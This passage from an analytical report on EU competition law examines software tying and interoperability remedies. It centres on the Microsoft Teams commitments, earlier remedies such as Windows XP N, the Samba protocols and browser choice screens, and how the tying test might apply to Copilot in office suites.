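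The Commission then compares the add-on's effective price, €6 per user in this example, with the dominant vendor's costs. If the vendor would save €8 per user by not supplying the add-on, an equally efficient rival would lose money at €6. The Commission may find such a discount abusive after considering how strong the vendor is, how many customers the offer reaches and how long it lasts. If the add-on costs only €5 per user over the long run, including its development, the Commission regards the discount as lawful. If the effective price is above what the vendor would save but below the long-run cost, the Commission also needs evidence of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition.

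The result of the calculation depends heavily on how the vendor spreads development costs, which are a large part of the cost of most software. The Commission may skip the calculation when the advantage is not monetary, or when an equally efficient rival could hardly emerge. It then relies on factors such as the size of the discount and the share of customers affected.

A discount for buying two products together can be hard to distinguish from a tie. If a vendor charged so much for the suite alone that almost nobody would buy it, the Commission could argue that the vendor was in effect refusing to sell the suite by itself.

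### Refusing to interoperate

Tying forces customers to take an additional product, while a refusal to interoperate denies rivals the technical connection their products need to work with the dominant one. Microsoft did both. It tied its media player to Windows, and it withheld information that rival makers of server software needed for their products to work smoothly with Windows. In 2007 the General Court upheld a separate finding of abuse for withholding that information.

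Courts are cautious about ordering a company to share something it built for itself, because this limits the company's freedom to choose its business partners and may discourage investment. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that such a refusal is abusive only if access is indispensable to compete and the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm requesting it. If that firm can find a substitute, even a less convenient one, it normally has no right to access. If the refusal concerns intellectual property, the firm seeking access must usually also plan to offer something new for which there is demand.

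*Android Auto* (C-233/23, 2025) relaxed the rule for platforms that are open to others. Android Auto displays phone apps on a car's screen. Enel X, part of an Italian energy group, asked Google to make the platform work with JuicePass, its app for finding and booking electric car charging points. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it about €102 million. Enel X could still offer its app on phones, so access to the car screen was not indispensable.

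The Court of Justice held that this did not matter, because Google had developed Android Auto for other companies' apps as well as its own. Refusing access to such a platform can be abusive if the refusal is capable of hindering competition. The fact that Enel X had stayed on the market did not by itself rule out abuse either.

Google had argued that it would need to develop a new template, a technical framework for that type of app. The Court held that this work did not in itself justify a refusal. Google could refuse if the connection would endanger the security or integrity of the platform, or if it was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to develop the template within a reasonable time, and could charge a fair fee.

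A vendor that ends a tie by selling the two products separately can therefore still break Article 102 if it gives competing products poor access to a platform it has opened to others.

### The case for integration

Software makers have often added functions that other companies once sold. In the early 1980s, people bought spelling checkers separately from word processors, so combining the two could have counted as unlawful tying under a test based on separate demand. Today few users would see them as different products, and a rule that kept them apart would have protected the makers of spelling checkers but harmed users.

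Integration can also save money and reduce risk. The vendor develops and distributes one product, the customer negotiates one contract, and a single team can find and fix security flaws that might go unnoticed between two companies' programs. In 2001 an American appeals court considered Microsoft's combination of its browser with Windows. It decided that the near-automatic American ban on tying should not apply to such software platforms, partly because the judges feared discouraging useful integration.

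The European Commission accepts that tying can lower costs, improve quality and make products more convenient. But the dominant vendor has to prove these benefits with more than general claims about efficiency, show that customers share in them, and show that it could not achieve them while restricting competition less.

The main reply to the case for integration is that a vendor can provide many of its benefits by offering the combined product without withholding the separate one. Customers who want a single contract and a single program can still choose them. Microsoft argued in the Media Player case that developers gained from knowing that every copy of Windows had the same media functions. The General Court replied that a dominant firm may not impose a standard on the market through tying, even if standardisation has advantages. It also found that Microsoft had not shown that integration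 made the player perform better.

Security is also a limited justification for tying. Hilti claimed that competing nails were unsafe in its nail guns, but the General Court held that it is not a dominant firm's role to remove products from the market because it considers them dangerous. Enforcing safety rules is the job of public authorities. A vendor may protect the security of its own product, as *Android Auto* confirmed, but only with measures proportionate to the risk.

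Google argued that pre-installing its search app and browser paid for Android, which it gave away. The General Court found that Google had failed to prove it needed these ties to recover its investment, though it did not reject the idea that a company may need to recover its investment.

The argument that a vendor could offer the products separately is weakest where a separate version would be expensive or work badly. If two functions share most of their code, the vendor may have to build and maintain a second product that few people want, and that cost becomes part of its justification for tying them. The argument is strongest where the vendor already sells the products separately to some customers, because it then struggles to show that doing so for the rest is impractical.

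## The Microsoft Teams case

Teams, Microsoft's program for chat, calls, video meetings and file sharing, is the closest precedent for an AI assistant added to an office suite. Microsoft included Teams in its business subscriptions from 2017, and a rival complained in 2020. The European Commission closed the case in September 2025 by accepting commitments from Microsoft, without deciding whether the company had broken the law.

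### How Teams reached its users

Slack, an American workplace chat program, opened to the public in February 2014 and had 2.3 million daily users two years later. Microsoft considered buying it for up to $8 billion but built its own program instead, according to *Slack Built the Better Chat, and Teams Won Anyway* (buckleyPLANET, 2026), an article by a longtime workplace software blogger. Teams launched worldwide on 14 March 2017 as part of Office 365, in plans for both small and large firms.

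Customers of those plans received Teams without ordering it or paying separately for it. A company that wanted Slack had to sign a second contract, pay for each employee, repeat its security review and run another administration system.

Slack complained to the Commission in July 2020. Salesforce, an American maker of customer relations software, bought Slack the following year. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 27 July 2023. In June 2024 it opened a second investigation after a complaint from alfaview, a German supplier of videoconferencing software.

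In 2023, before the Commission had brought charges, Microsoft began selling its office suites without Teams and Teams on its own. It also created ways for other companies' software to host its Office web applications, according to *No more Teams huddle?*, a note on the case by the law firm Hausfeld. The Commission considered these changes insufficient, and on 25 June 2024 it sent Microsoft a statement of objections, which sets out its preliminary charges so that the company can answer them.

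### The alleged harm

The European Commission alleged that Microsoft had tied Teams to Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook since at least April 2019. The tie gave Teams a distribution advantage because businesses received it with programs they were already buying. Limited interoperability between Teams' rivals and Microsoft's other programs increased that advantage. People who meet in a rival program still keep their calendar in Outlook and their documents in Word, so a poor connection to those programs gives them a daily reason to use Teams instead.

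The Commission also suspected that tying Teams to Microsoft's office suite protected the suite from competition. A company that buys chat, meetings and storage from specialist vendors has some experience combining products, and may find it easier to replace Outlook or Word later. If Teams keeps those vendors small, they pose less of a threat to Microsoft's sales of the full suite.

Microsoft (2025) presents the same history as ordinary product development. It traces the communication tools in its suites back to Office Communicator in 2007, followed by Lync and Skype for Business Online, and argues that business customers expect such tools in a modern suite. Many probably do, but Slack and alfaview sold their tools separately, and under the tying test, separate demand for the added product counts against treating it as part of the suite.

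It is harder to say how much of Teams's success the tie explains. A Microsoft spokesperson attributed Slack's weaker growth to "inferior capabilities" when the pandemic began in 2020, and pointed out that Zoom, another independent rival, had grown faster. According to buckleyPLANET, bundling did get Teams installed, but users stayed because it kept conversations, files, meetings and permissions together, while Slack left documents in other systems and was late to add video. Zoom's growth shows that a rival could expand despite the tie, but it is weaker evidence about chat, which was not Zoom's main product.

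The explanation based on quality also partly overlaps with the Commission's. Teams could combine files and permissions so well partly because Microsoft owned the systems that held them, and the Commission objected that rivals had poorer access to Microsoft's programs. Slack, however, was itself responsible for moving into video late. The Commission did not have to determine how much each factor contributed, because Article 102 requires only that a tie be capable of foreclosing competition.

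### What Microsoft promised

Between 16 May and 16 June 2025 the Commission market-tested Microsoft's offer by publishing it and asking competitors and customers to comment. Microsoft then improved the offer, Slack and alfaview withdrew their complaints, and the Commission made the commitments binding on 12 September 2025. The commitments protect customers who buy in the European Economic Area (EEA), but Microsoft decided to apply the same range of suites and prices worldwide.

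Microsoft must sell versions of its Office 365 and Microsoft 365 business suites without Teams, at an appreciably lower price. Its May offer specified that the suites with and without Teams would otherwise be identical. Any relevant Microsoft website that advertises a suite with Teams must also show the version without it.

**The price gap.** After the market test Microsoft raised the gap by 50% for some suites, including those for smaller businesses. On Business Standard, for example, it went from €2 to €3. Microsoft lists the final minimum differences, which took effect on 1 November 2025:

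| Suite | Minimum gap per user per month | Saving for 100 users per year |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E3 and E5, Office 365 E3 and E5 | €8.00 ($8.55) | €9,600 |
| Microsoft 365 Business Standard and Premium, Office 365 E1 | €3.00 ($3.21) | €3,600 |
| Microsoft 365 Business Basic | €1.50 ($1.61) | €1,800 |
| Microsoft 365 F3, for frontline staff such as shop workers | €1.00 ($1.07) | €1,200 |

Microsoft introduced the price gap for F3 voluntarily, and the binding commitments do not require it. Microsoft must also charge at least €8 for the separate enterprise version of Teams and €3 for the small-business version. Without these minimum prices, it could have sold Teams for almost nothing to anyone who bought a suite without it.

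Microsoft may not give a higher percentage discount on Teams, or on suites with Teams, than on suites without it. Without this rule, its sales staff could have closed the price gap between the suites in private negotiations.

Large organisations often sign three-year agreements. For five years, existing customers in the EEA with multi-year contracts may switch to the matching suite without Teams at each annual order date. They pay the current price, keep their percentage discount, and may run the suite in data centres anywhere in the world.

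These guarantees on switching and discounts apply to customers who buy directly from Microsoft. Microsoft must offer resellers equal percentage discounts on both versions, but a reseller sets its own prices and may decide whether to let its customers switch early. An organisation that buys through a reseller may therefore not get the full price difference between the versions.

Microsoft must give vendors that compete with Teams effective interoperability with some of its products. Its May offer defined this as access "effectively equivalent" to what Teams gets. This access covers email and calendars in Exchange, files in SharePoint and OneDrive, identities in Entra ID, notifications, and information on whether a colleague is available. Rivals get refinements to existing connections at the same time as Teams, and connections for entirely new functions within 30 days. Microsoft may charge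 for access, but only to recover the cost of the service. The offer also covers data that Teams uses for its AI features, but only for vendors that compete with Teams or connect such rivals to Microsoft's products.

Competing vendors may also embed the web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint in their own programs. Under the May offer, a one-time fee of $100,000 plus $0.006 for each ordinary session counts as reasonable, because Microsoft had negotiated those terms with a competitor. Salesforce can easily afford that, but it is a considerable sum for a small vendor.

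Rivals may place prominent add-ins in Microsoft's programs, such as an Outlook button that schedules a meeting in their service, but they cannot take over the buttons that start Teams. Microsoft removes those buttons from suites sold without Teams, and each competitor has to build its own replacement. The Commission's summary of the changes made after the market test includes better published information on interoperability, but no change to these technical terms.

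Customers in the EEA may extract their Teams messages to use in a competing program. Under the May offer, the export must include group memberships and permissions, use a standard file format, and be free for customers who are switching. Microsoft must also supply a simple export tool for organisations with up to 500 users.

Most of Microsoft's commitments last seven years, until September 2032, but those on interoperability and data export last ten. A monitoring trustee, independent of Microsoft but paid by it, reports to the Commission and mediates when a competitor complains. If mediation fails, the dispute goes to fast-track arbitration. Competitors can also complain to the Commission at any time. If Microsoft breaks a commitment, the Commission can fine it without having to prove an abuse, or impose a penalty of 5% of daily turnover for each day of non-compliance.

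### What one customer saves

From November 2025, Office 365 E3 without Teams cost $14.45 per user per month, according to *Microsoft Faces Fresh UK Antitrust Challenge From Slack Over Teams Bundling* (Devlin, 2026). Adding the minimum price gap of $8.55 gives $23.00 for the version with Teams. A company with 1,000 employees on E3 would cut its monthly bill from $23,000 to $14,450 by dropping Teams, saving $102,600 a year.

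A company that buys the suite without Teams saves $8.55 per user but probably still needs a chat and meeting program. If a rival charges $6 per user, the company pays $20.45 in total, which is $2.55 less than it paid with Teams. If the rival charges $10, the company pays $24.45, which is more than it paid with Teams. A rival can therefore compete on price alone up to $8.55. When the suite included Teams, a rival program at any price above zero was an extra cost.

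A company that drops Teams and later buys it separately at the minimum price pays $23.00 in total again. At these prices Microsoft gives no discount for buying the two together, so customers lose no discount by choosing a competing product. At least on paper, Microsoft no longer has a mixed-bundling advantage.

Negotiated discounts reduce the saving. If the company has 20% off, it pays $18.40 with Teams and $11.56 without, so a rival can charge up to $6.84 without raising the total bill. For small firms on Business Basic, that limit is only €1.50 per user. Microsoft also keeps the price gap fixed in dollars for seven years, over which inflation of 2% a year would reduce its real value by about 13%.

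The price gap also leaves out the difficulty of switching. Employees have to learn a new program, the IT department has to move old conversations, and clients and suppliers may go on sending Teams invitations. A company that has used Teams since 2019 might reasonably pay $8.55 a month per person to avoid this.

### What a commitments decision proves

The Commission closed the case under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU law on enforcing the competition rules, so it made no finding that Microsoft had infringed Article 102. Microsoft's offer stated that it was not an admission of infringement. Loyens & Loeff, a law firm, notes that Microsoft avoided the risk of a significant fine.

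The Commission had reached only a preliminary view that the bundling was illegal, though Devlin writes that in the EU's assessment Microsoft had been "illegally bundling" Teams since April 2019. No court has examined whether Teams and the suite are separate products or whether tying them could foreclose Slack.

The remedy also does not show what the law requires, because Microsoft may have accepted terms that a court would never have imposed in order to end the case. In *Alrosa* (2010), a case about rough diamonds, the Court of Justice held that the Commission need not limit commitments to what it could have ordered after finding an infringement. It mainly has to check that they address its concerns and that the company has not offered less burdensome ones that would do so equally well.

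The decision still has some legal force beyond Microsoft's promises. In *Gasorba* (2017), a case about a Spanish petrol station's contract with the oil company Repsol, the Court of Justice held that national courts remain free to examine conduct covered by commitments, but must treat the Commission's preliminary assessment as an indication, and possibly as initial evidence, that the conduct was anticompetitive.

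The Teams case shows that the Commission was willing to charge Microsoft over a cloud service included in a suite, and which commitments it accepted to settle the case. The CMA, Britain's competition authority, cited those commitments when it opened its own Microsoft investigation. The law firm Macfarlanes sees this as a possible sign that the CMA is interested in similar measures, perhaps for other programs too. Competition Commissioner Teresa Ribera welcomed the settlement as a suitable solution for fast-moving digital markets but insisted that the Commission would still use tougher enforcement where necessary, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*.

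### Results since November 2025

Neither Microsoft nor the Commission appears to have published how many customers have chosen a suite without Teams. The monitoring trustee reports to the Commission, not to the public. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because the remedy gives customers an alternative and their choices are the only way to tell whether they want it.

Since 1 November 2025, Microsoft has again let new customers worldwide order enterprise suites that include Teams, which they could not do after the earlier unbundling. The Commission's remedy allows Microsoft to sell suites with Teams as long as it also offers them without Teams at a sufficiently lower price. A buyer who doesn't think much about the choice can therefore easily end up with Teams.

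Market share figures do not yet show an effect. Devlin gives Teams about 37% of the worldwide market for team collaboration software and about 320 million monthly users, against about 13% and 65 million for Slack. The 84% estimated for Microsoft in the EU in 2023 covered a different region and probably different products, so the lower figure does not mean that Microsoft has lost market share. A useful comparison would measure the same market in the same way before and after November 2025.

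There is no public finding that Microsoft has broken a commitment. The companies involved judge the outcome differently. When the Commission accepted the commitments, Sabastian Niles, Salesforce's president and chief legal officer, called them a "meaningful step forward" and urged rigorous monitoring, but spoke of "many years of lost competition", as ITPro's *Salesforce says ‘Microsoft’s anticompetitive tying of Teams' harmed business* reports. Alfaview had already withdrawn its complaint after the market test, which suggests the improved offer met its main demands. Microsoft's vice president for European government affairs, Nanna-Louise Linde, promised to carry out the new obligations "promptly and fully", according to RTÉ's *EU accepts Microsoft's commitments to address competition concerns over Teams platform*.

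On 23 April 2026 Slack and Salesforce sued Microsoft at the High Court in London over the same bundling. The claim may be a sign of how little the concessions meant to Slack, as Devlin reads it, but a company satisfied with the new rules could still sue over the old conduct, since commitments don't compensate rivals for past losses. Slack used the past tense when it told the trade site Salesforce Ben that Microsoft's practices had "harmed competition". Microsoft answered that the case "lacks merit". The court will have to assess the evidence itself because the Commission made no finding of infringement on which Slack could rely.

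In June 2026 Microsoft told the British authority that customers have a choice, because they need not deploy Teams and because Slack had grown to tens of millions of daily users while competing with it. Slack's growth shows that Microsoft did not drive Slack out of the market, but it does not show how large Slack would have become without the tie.

Element, a British supplier of secure messaging software that also competes with Teams, told the same authority that the bundling of Teams still reinforces Microsoft's position. Element would gain from stricter rules, so its testimony needs support from sales data. But Element sells in a market where Microsoft already offers the suites without Teams, and its testimony suggests that their lower price has not been enough to win over many customers.

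The Commission has itself had difficulty replacing Teams. In 2026 it began testing Element Pro, from the company Element, as a backup and to reduce its dependence on Microsoft. Claessens (2026) reports in *La Commission européenne veut se passer de Microsoft Teams* that the first reactions were unenthusiastic.

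## What earlier unbundling, choice and interoperability remedies achieved

Competition remedies for software fall into four types. Unbundling requires the vendor to sell its main product without the added one. Interoperability duties require it to give rivals the technical information or access their products need. Choice remedies make the vendor ask users which product they want, or stop it from fixing the default by contract. Structural remedies change the company itself, for example by making it sell a business. The Teams commitments combine unbundling with interoperability, both of which the Commission had imposed on Microsoft in 2004.

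### Windows without Media Player

The 2004 decision gave Microsoft 90 days to offer PC makers a version of Windows without its media player, Out-Law News reported at the time. The Commission expected PC makers to choose a player to include, so that the combination would reflect consumers' wishes rather than Microsoft's.

Microsoft fought the order and then proposed calling the product "Windows XP Reduced Media Edition". It released Windows XP N in June 2005, about a year after the deadline, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows XP N Not Catching on in Europe* (2005).

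The decision barred Microsoft from offering a discount to customers who took the player. R. Hewitt Pate, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, pointed out that it did not bar Microsoft from charging the same price for both versions. Microsoft charged the same price, and the British retailer PC World told McLauchlin (2005), a reporter for European Voice, that it would not stock XP N for that reason.

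*Microsoft Begins Defense of Self Against EU* (Sutherland, 2006) reports that Microsoft had sold 1,787 copies of XP N in Europe by April 2006, against 35.5 million of the full version, or about one for every 20,000. These were sales to shops and distributors, and many copies may never have reached a user. The French chain Fnac had placed 46% of the orders. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft Cites ‘Errors’ by EU Antitrust Panel* reports that no PC maker installed XP N, although about 90% of Windows sales came with a new computer.

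Microsoft's lawyer told the court that failing to offer "a product which nobody wants" could not be an abuse. A lawyer for its rivals replied that the sales figures proved how firmly the tie already held the market. A simpler explanation is that XP N removed a program at no saving and gave PC makers no new freedom. They could already add rival players to the full version of Windows, and an American settlement with Microsoft let them make one of those players the default. By Microsoft's count, the average European PC came with 1.4 media players in 2004 and 3.2 in 2006, so PC makers were adding players without removing Microsoft's. Economides and Lianos (2010), who studied the European remedies against Microsoft, considered it "almost mathematically certain" that XP N would sell badly at the same price.

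A price gap would have been harder to set for Microsoft's media player than for Teams, because Microsoft and its rivals gave their players away, so the Commission had no market price to subtract. The General Court remarked in 2007 that the Commission could still examine Microsoft's charging the same price for Windows with and without the player and adopt a new decision, but the Commission does not appear to have done so.

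Economides and Lianos preferred shipping Windows with three rival media players and letting the user choose, a remedy Microsoft had reportedly offered before the decision. This would have given only the three selected companies the same reach as Microsoft.

The remedy also came about six years after the tie began. By then the market was moving in a direction neither side had predicted, with Apple's format coming to lead in music downloads and Adobe's Flash in web video. As a result, Microsoft's formats never gained the dominance the Commission feared, and XP N played no part in this. The Teams remedy took about as long, but Teams still had hundreds of millions of users when the remedy arrived, so the delay may matter more in that case.

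### Information for rival servers

A work-group server stores an office's shared files, runs its printers and checks who may log in. Microsoft withheld information from rival server makers about its protocols, the rules by which Windows machines exchange messages. The American server maker Sun Microsystems asked for this information in September 1998 and Microsoft refused, according to *Freeing up the Windows workgroup protocols* (Tridgell, 2007). The 2004 decision gave Microsoft 120 days to disclose the information on reasonable terms.

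Microsoft took more than three years to comply with the Commission's order to disclose interoperability information. In July 2006 the Commission imposed a penalty of €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days on which Microsoft had not delivered complete information. It imposed another €899 million in February 2008 because Microsoft had asked unreasonable prices for the documents, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes €899 million penalty on Microsoft for non-compliance* (2008). This second penalty covered 21 June 2006 to 22 October 2007, according to Crowell & Moring's *Record Fine (EUR 899 million) Imposed on Microsoft Today*. Competition Commissioner Neelie Kroes argued that such prices made the offer of the information "pointless". The General Court cut the 2008 penalty to €860 million in 2012, according to *Microsoft's €899M non-compliance penalty, cut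 to €860M*, an entry in an online list of fines.

The two penalties came to more than twice the original fine of €497 million, but they may still have been smaller than what Microsoft gained from delay. By 2008 the Commission had fined Microsoft €1.68 billion in total, or about three weeks of sales based on the 2006 revenue of €29.7 billion reported by the German broadcaster DW. Economides and Lianos argue that a dominant firm can rationally accept a fine if the violation secures its position for years.

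The information eventually reached Samba, a free program that lets computers running Linux and similar systems act as servers for Windows PCs. On 20 December 2007, three months after Microsoft lost in court, a non-profit foundation signed an agreement with Microsoft that gave Samba and other free software projects access to the protocol documents, as Samba (2007) announced. The foundation paid a one-time fee of €10,000, and developers who used the documents had to sign a confidentiality agreement, according to CRN's *Microsoft Strikes Open Source Deal With Samba*. Samba needed a flat fee because a project that gives its program away cannot pay a royalty on each copy.

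Five years later, Samba 4.0 could do the work of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users and their permissions. The Register (2012) wrote that organisations could now for the first time replace such Microsoft servers, priced from $501, with free software. Samba credited Microsoft's documents and testing help from Microsoft's engineers. The remedy produced a working alternative, but almost nine years after the order and fourteen years after Sun's request. Sun had settled with Microsoft within days of the 2004 decision. Economides and Lianos call the Samba agreement the decision's only positive outcome.

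They give much of the credit to a monitoring trustee, who checked at Microsoft's expense that its disclosures were complete and accurate. The trustee had gained the trust of Microsoft's engineers and mediated between them and Samba. In September 2007, however, the General Court annulled this part of the decision. It held that the Commission could not give an outsider powers it had no authority to delegate, with no time limit and at Microsoft's expense. The trustee's success with Samba came after the judgment, before the Commission replaced the post with experts hired case by case. The Teams commitments could include a trustee paid by Microsoft because Microsoft agreed to one.

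### The browser choice screen on Windows

In January 2009, after a complaint by the Norwegian browser maker Opera, the Commission objected to Microsoft supplying Windows with its browser, Internet Explorer, built in. Microsoft first planned to sell Windows 7 in Europe only without a browser. This resembled XP N, except that the new version would have replaced the standard one. The Commission liked the freedom the plan gave PC makers but criticised how it treated people who bought Windows in a shop, who would have received a link to download Internet Explorer.

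Microsoft then offered a choice screen, and on 16 December 2009 the Commission made that commitment binding for five years. Microsoft had to send the screen as an update to existing and new PCs on which Internet Explorer was the default. The screen listed the twelve most used browsers, with the top five in view and the other seven reached by scrolling sideways. PC makers could also switch Internet Explorer off and install another browser, and Microsoft promised not to retaliate.

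Users downloaded 84 million browsers through the browser choice screen between March and November 2010. Microsoft then left the screen out of an update to Windows 7 from May 2011 until July 2012, and 15 million users in the EU did not see it, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Microsoft for non-compliance with browser choice commitments* (2013). The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, about €37 per affected user, the first time it had fined a company for breaking commitments. The fine was 1.02% of Microsoft's turnover, after a reduction for admitting the mistake and cooperating, according to the law firm Jones Day (2013).

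Anyone who set up one of those PCs could have noticed that the screen was missing, yet the lapse lasted 14 months. The Teams trustee has to find breaches of a duty to give rivals equal technical access, which are much harder to spot because only Microsoft knows exactly what access its own programs get.

### Choice screens and contracts on phones

After the Commission's 2018 decision on Android, Google changed its European contracts. Phone makers could license the Play Store without Google's search app and Chrome, but only for a fee, whereas the old package had been free. Google also offered to pay them for installing Chrome and promoting its search service. In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, the most thorough study of these remedies, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) find no significant change in Google's search share after the contracts changed. The study's appendix suggests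 that Google's payments gave phone makers enough reason to keep installing its apps. Unbundling does little if the vendor returns the price difference through another contract. The equal-discount rule in the Teams commitments guards against a similar risk.

Google also introduced choice screens. From March 2020, people setting up a new Android device in the EEA chose a search engine from a short list, and rival search engines bid at auction for places on it. Google dropped the auction in September 2021 and then listed the most popular engines free of charge.

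Russia and Turkey went further. In Russia, Google had to end its exclusive contracts with phone makers and show a choice screen to all Android users, including those who already owned a phone. Turkey's competition authority ordered Google to stop requiring phone makers to make it the default search service and banned payments that would have had the same effect, but it did not require a choice screen. Huawei, one of the largest phone makers in Turkey, soon made the Russian search engine Yandex its default.

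The Digital Markets Act has required browser choice screens on phones since 7 March 2024, and Apple and Google applied the requirement differently. Apple showed its screen to every iPhone user who opened Safari after a software update. At first users could skip the choice by tapping "Not Now". Apple later removed that button, made users scroll through the whole list, and gave the chosen browser Safari's place in the row of icons at the bottom of the home screen. Google mainly showed its screen on new or reset devices where Chrome was the default, and Chrome usually kept its place on the home screen whatever the user chose.

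Euronews (2026) reports that the Commission has fined no company for breaking the Act's rules on defaults. The Commission closed an investigation into Apple's browser choice screen after Apple agreed to make the screen easier to use.

### How far users moved

The table shows the estimated effects on the dominant product. A fall of one point means, for example, from 96% to 95% of use.

| Intervention | Who chose | Effect on the dominant product |
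|---|---|---|
| Windows browser choice screen, from 2010 | PC users with Internet Explorer as default | Internet Explorer down about 2 points |
| Android choice screen in the EEA, from 2020 | People setting up a new device | Google search down less than 1 point |
| Android remedy in Russia | Phone makers and all Android users | Google search down more than 10 points |
| Android remedy in Turkey | Phone makers | Google search down more than 10 points |
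| Digital Markets Act, from 2024 | iPhone users; people setting up a new Android device | Google search down 0.56 points; Chrome down 1.8 points |

The three Android estimates come from Decarolis and colleagues, and the others from *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* by the legal scholar Vasquez Duque (2025). Both studies compare countries that had the remedy with similar countries that did not. The comparison matters most for Windows. After 2010, Internet Explorer lost ground almost as quickly in the United States and Australia, where nobody saw the choice screen, as in countries that had it, so its decline alone does not show that the screen worked. People were already moving to Firefox and Chrome, and many of the 84 million downloads might have happened without the screen.

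Vasquez Duque concludes that choice screens barely move markets, because most people who use Google or Chrome prefer them. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*. They compared daily use of Mozilla's Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries and 43 others from 2022 to 2025. From 15 months after the Digital Markets Act's choice screens began, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android than it would otherwise have been. Mozilla has a commercial interest in the result, supplied the data and employs two of the researchers, but the data are counts of actual use rather than survey answers.

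The two findings are compatible because Firefox started from a small base on phones. It averaged about 4.8 million daily mobile users in the EU over the whole period, so the combined increase of 26% amounts to roughly a million users in a population of some 450 million. Vasquez Duque also found that Firefox gained less than half a percentage point of the browser market. A choice screen can therefore double a small rival's use on one platform while barely changing the leader's share. Chrome's share is also an imperfect measure of the effect on iPhones, where Safari is the default and some users who leave it will choose Chrome.

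Researchers still disagree on whether better-designed choice screens would help. Mozilla's *Can browser choice screens be effective* (2023), a large online experiment, concluded that choice screens affect people's decisions. Vasquez Duque objects that paid participants look at a screen far more carefully than people who want to start using a new phone.

Akesson and colleagues estimate that Firefox use on iPhones was about 59% higher in the tenth month, when Apple released the stricter screen, and about 98% higher three months later. Apple changed several things at once and showed the screen again to people who still had Safari as their default, so the study doesn't show which change mattered. But seeing a screen clearly mattered. The Android screens reached people only as they replaced their phones, and the effect there grew slowly. Akesson and colleagues estimate that Firefox use rose by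 between 33% and 68% among people who saw an Android screen.

Showing choice screens to more users would do less to reduce Google's share of search. An early version of the study by Decarolis and colleagues estimated that Google would have lost about 3 percentage points if every Android user had seen the screen. It predicted a similar loss if Google's largest rival in each country had always appeared on the list. That version put the effect of the actual EEA remedy at almost 2 points, compared with less than 1 in the later version. The free screen of September 2021 came close to testing the prediction about rivals, and Google's share did not fall, although the data ended only four months later.

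The larger changes in Russia and Turkey had causes that other countries may lack. Yandex was a strong and familiar search engine in Russia, and Vasquez Duque notes that political and cultural loyalty may have helped it. In Turkey, American export restrictions had given Huawei a separate reason to replace Google. But both remedies also changed the default, or let phone makers change it, so that status quo bias favoured Yandex.

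*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an American field experiment that supports the same conclusion. The researchers changed some users' default from Google to Microsoft's Bing, and many never switched back. Of the Google users they paid to try Bing, 33% wanted to keep it. The experiment suggests that getting people to use an alternative lowers Google's share more than making them choose from a list.

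In most organisations an administrator chooses the office software for everyone, which is closer to the Turkish remedy than to a choice screen on each employee's phone. The administrator's decision can move thousands of users, but the administrator needs a reason to switch, as Huawei had, and an alternative that works with the company's other systems.

### Breaking up a company

Under Article 7 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can impose a structural remedy after finding an infringement if the remedy is proportionate to the infringement and necessary to end it. It can do so only if no behavioural remedy, meaning an order about conduct, would be equally effective, or if any equally effective one would burden the company more. According to the regulation's preamble, changing the structure a company had before the infringement is proportionate only if that structure creates a substantial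 risk of lasting or repeated infringement.

The Commission has used this power in an abuse case at least once, on a small scale. In 2016 it found that Altstoff Recycling Austria, a waste management company, had kept competitors out of its household collection network. It fined the company €6 million and required it to sell part of the network, as the company had proposed. Larger sales have come from commitments, without a finding of abuse. The German energy companies E.ON and RWE agreed to sell their high-voltage electricity network and gas network in 2008 and 2009 respectively. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology and took the preliminary view that only selling part of that business would remove Google's conflicts of interest.

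Microsoft came closest to a break-up in the United States. In 2000, after a remedy hearing that took less than a day, a federal judge ordered it to split into one company for Windows and another for its applications, including Office. An appeals court set the order aside in 2001, and the government stopped seeking a break-up.

The main argument for the split was that it would remove the motive for the abuse. A company that sold only Windows would gain nothing by favouring one maker of applications, so its conduct would not need policing. Economides and Lianos answer that conduct orders could achieve the same with less disruption, and that nothing in the plan would have permanently stopped the two companies from entering each other's markets. They also expected the Windows company to raise its prices, since it would no longer have other products to promote. Their confidence in conduct orders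 is somewhat at odds with their own account of XP N, although a bad price rule is easier to correct than a bad break-up.

The legal conditions would make it hard to separate Microsoft's office programs from its other products today. Microsoft could point to the Teams commitments as a milder remedy. The Commission would struggle to show that such a remedy does not work while there are no published figures on how many customers buy the suites without Teams.

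## Applying the tying test to AI assistants in office software

The European Commission does not appear to have opened a formal case on Copilot in Microsoft's business suites. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), which opened the British competition authority's own inquiry in May, names three foreign measures that the authority wanted to examine closely: the EU's Teams commitments, Microsoft's gatekeeper duties for Windows, and the German designation. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026), which complained to the CMA about Copilot in June, cited the Teams case and the browser choice screen as its precedents against Microsoft. The CMA and the provider both had reason to mention a Copilot case if they knew of one. There may still be a confidential complaint, since the Commission can study one for years before it opens proceedings.

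If Microsoft dominates office suites, as its market shares suggest, the outcome of a tying case would depend largely on how it packages the assistant.

### Whether the assistant is a separate product

Microsoft's price list is good evidence that Copilot is a separate product from the office suite. Microsoft has charged separately for Copilot since 2023 and now sells it without a suite. In June, it told the CMA that Copilot is deployed as an "optional paid add-on". OpenAI and Anthropic also sell assistants to companies that get their office programs elsewhere. The General Court relied on the same kinds of fact in the Media Player case.

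Microsoft also told the CMA that suppliers now offer AI functions with all modern software, and that every major technology company has to add them to products its customers already use. This repeats the spelling-checker argument and has some force, but it is hard to reconcile with the description of Copilot as an optional extra. If customers can sensibly do without Copilot, it is not yet part of the suite in the way a spelling checker is.

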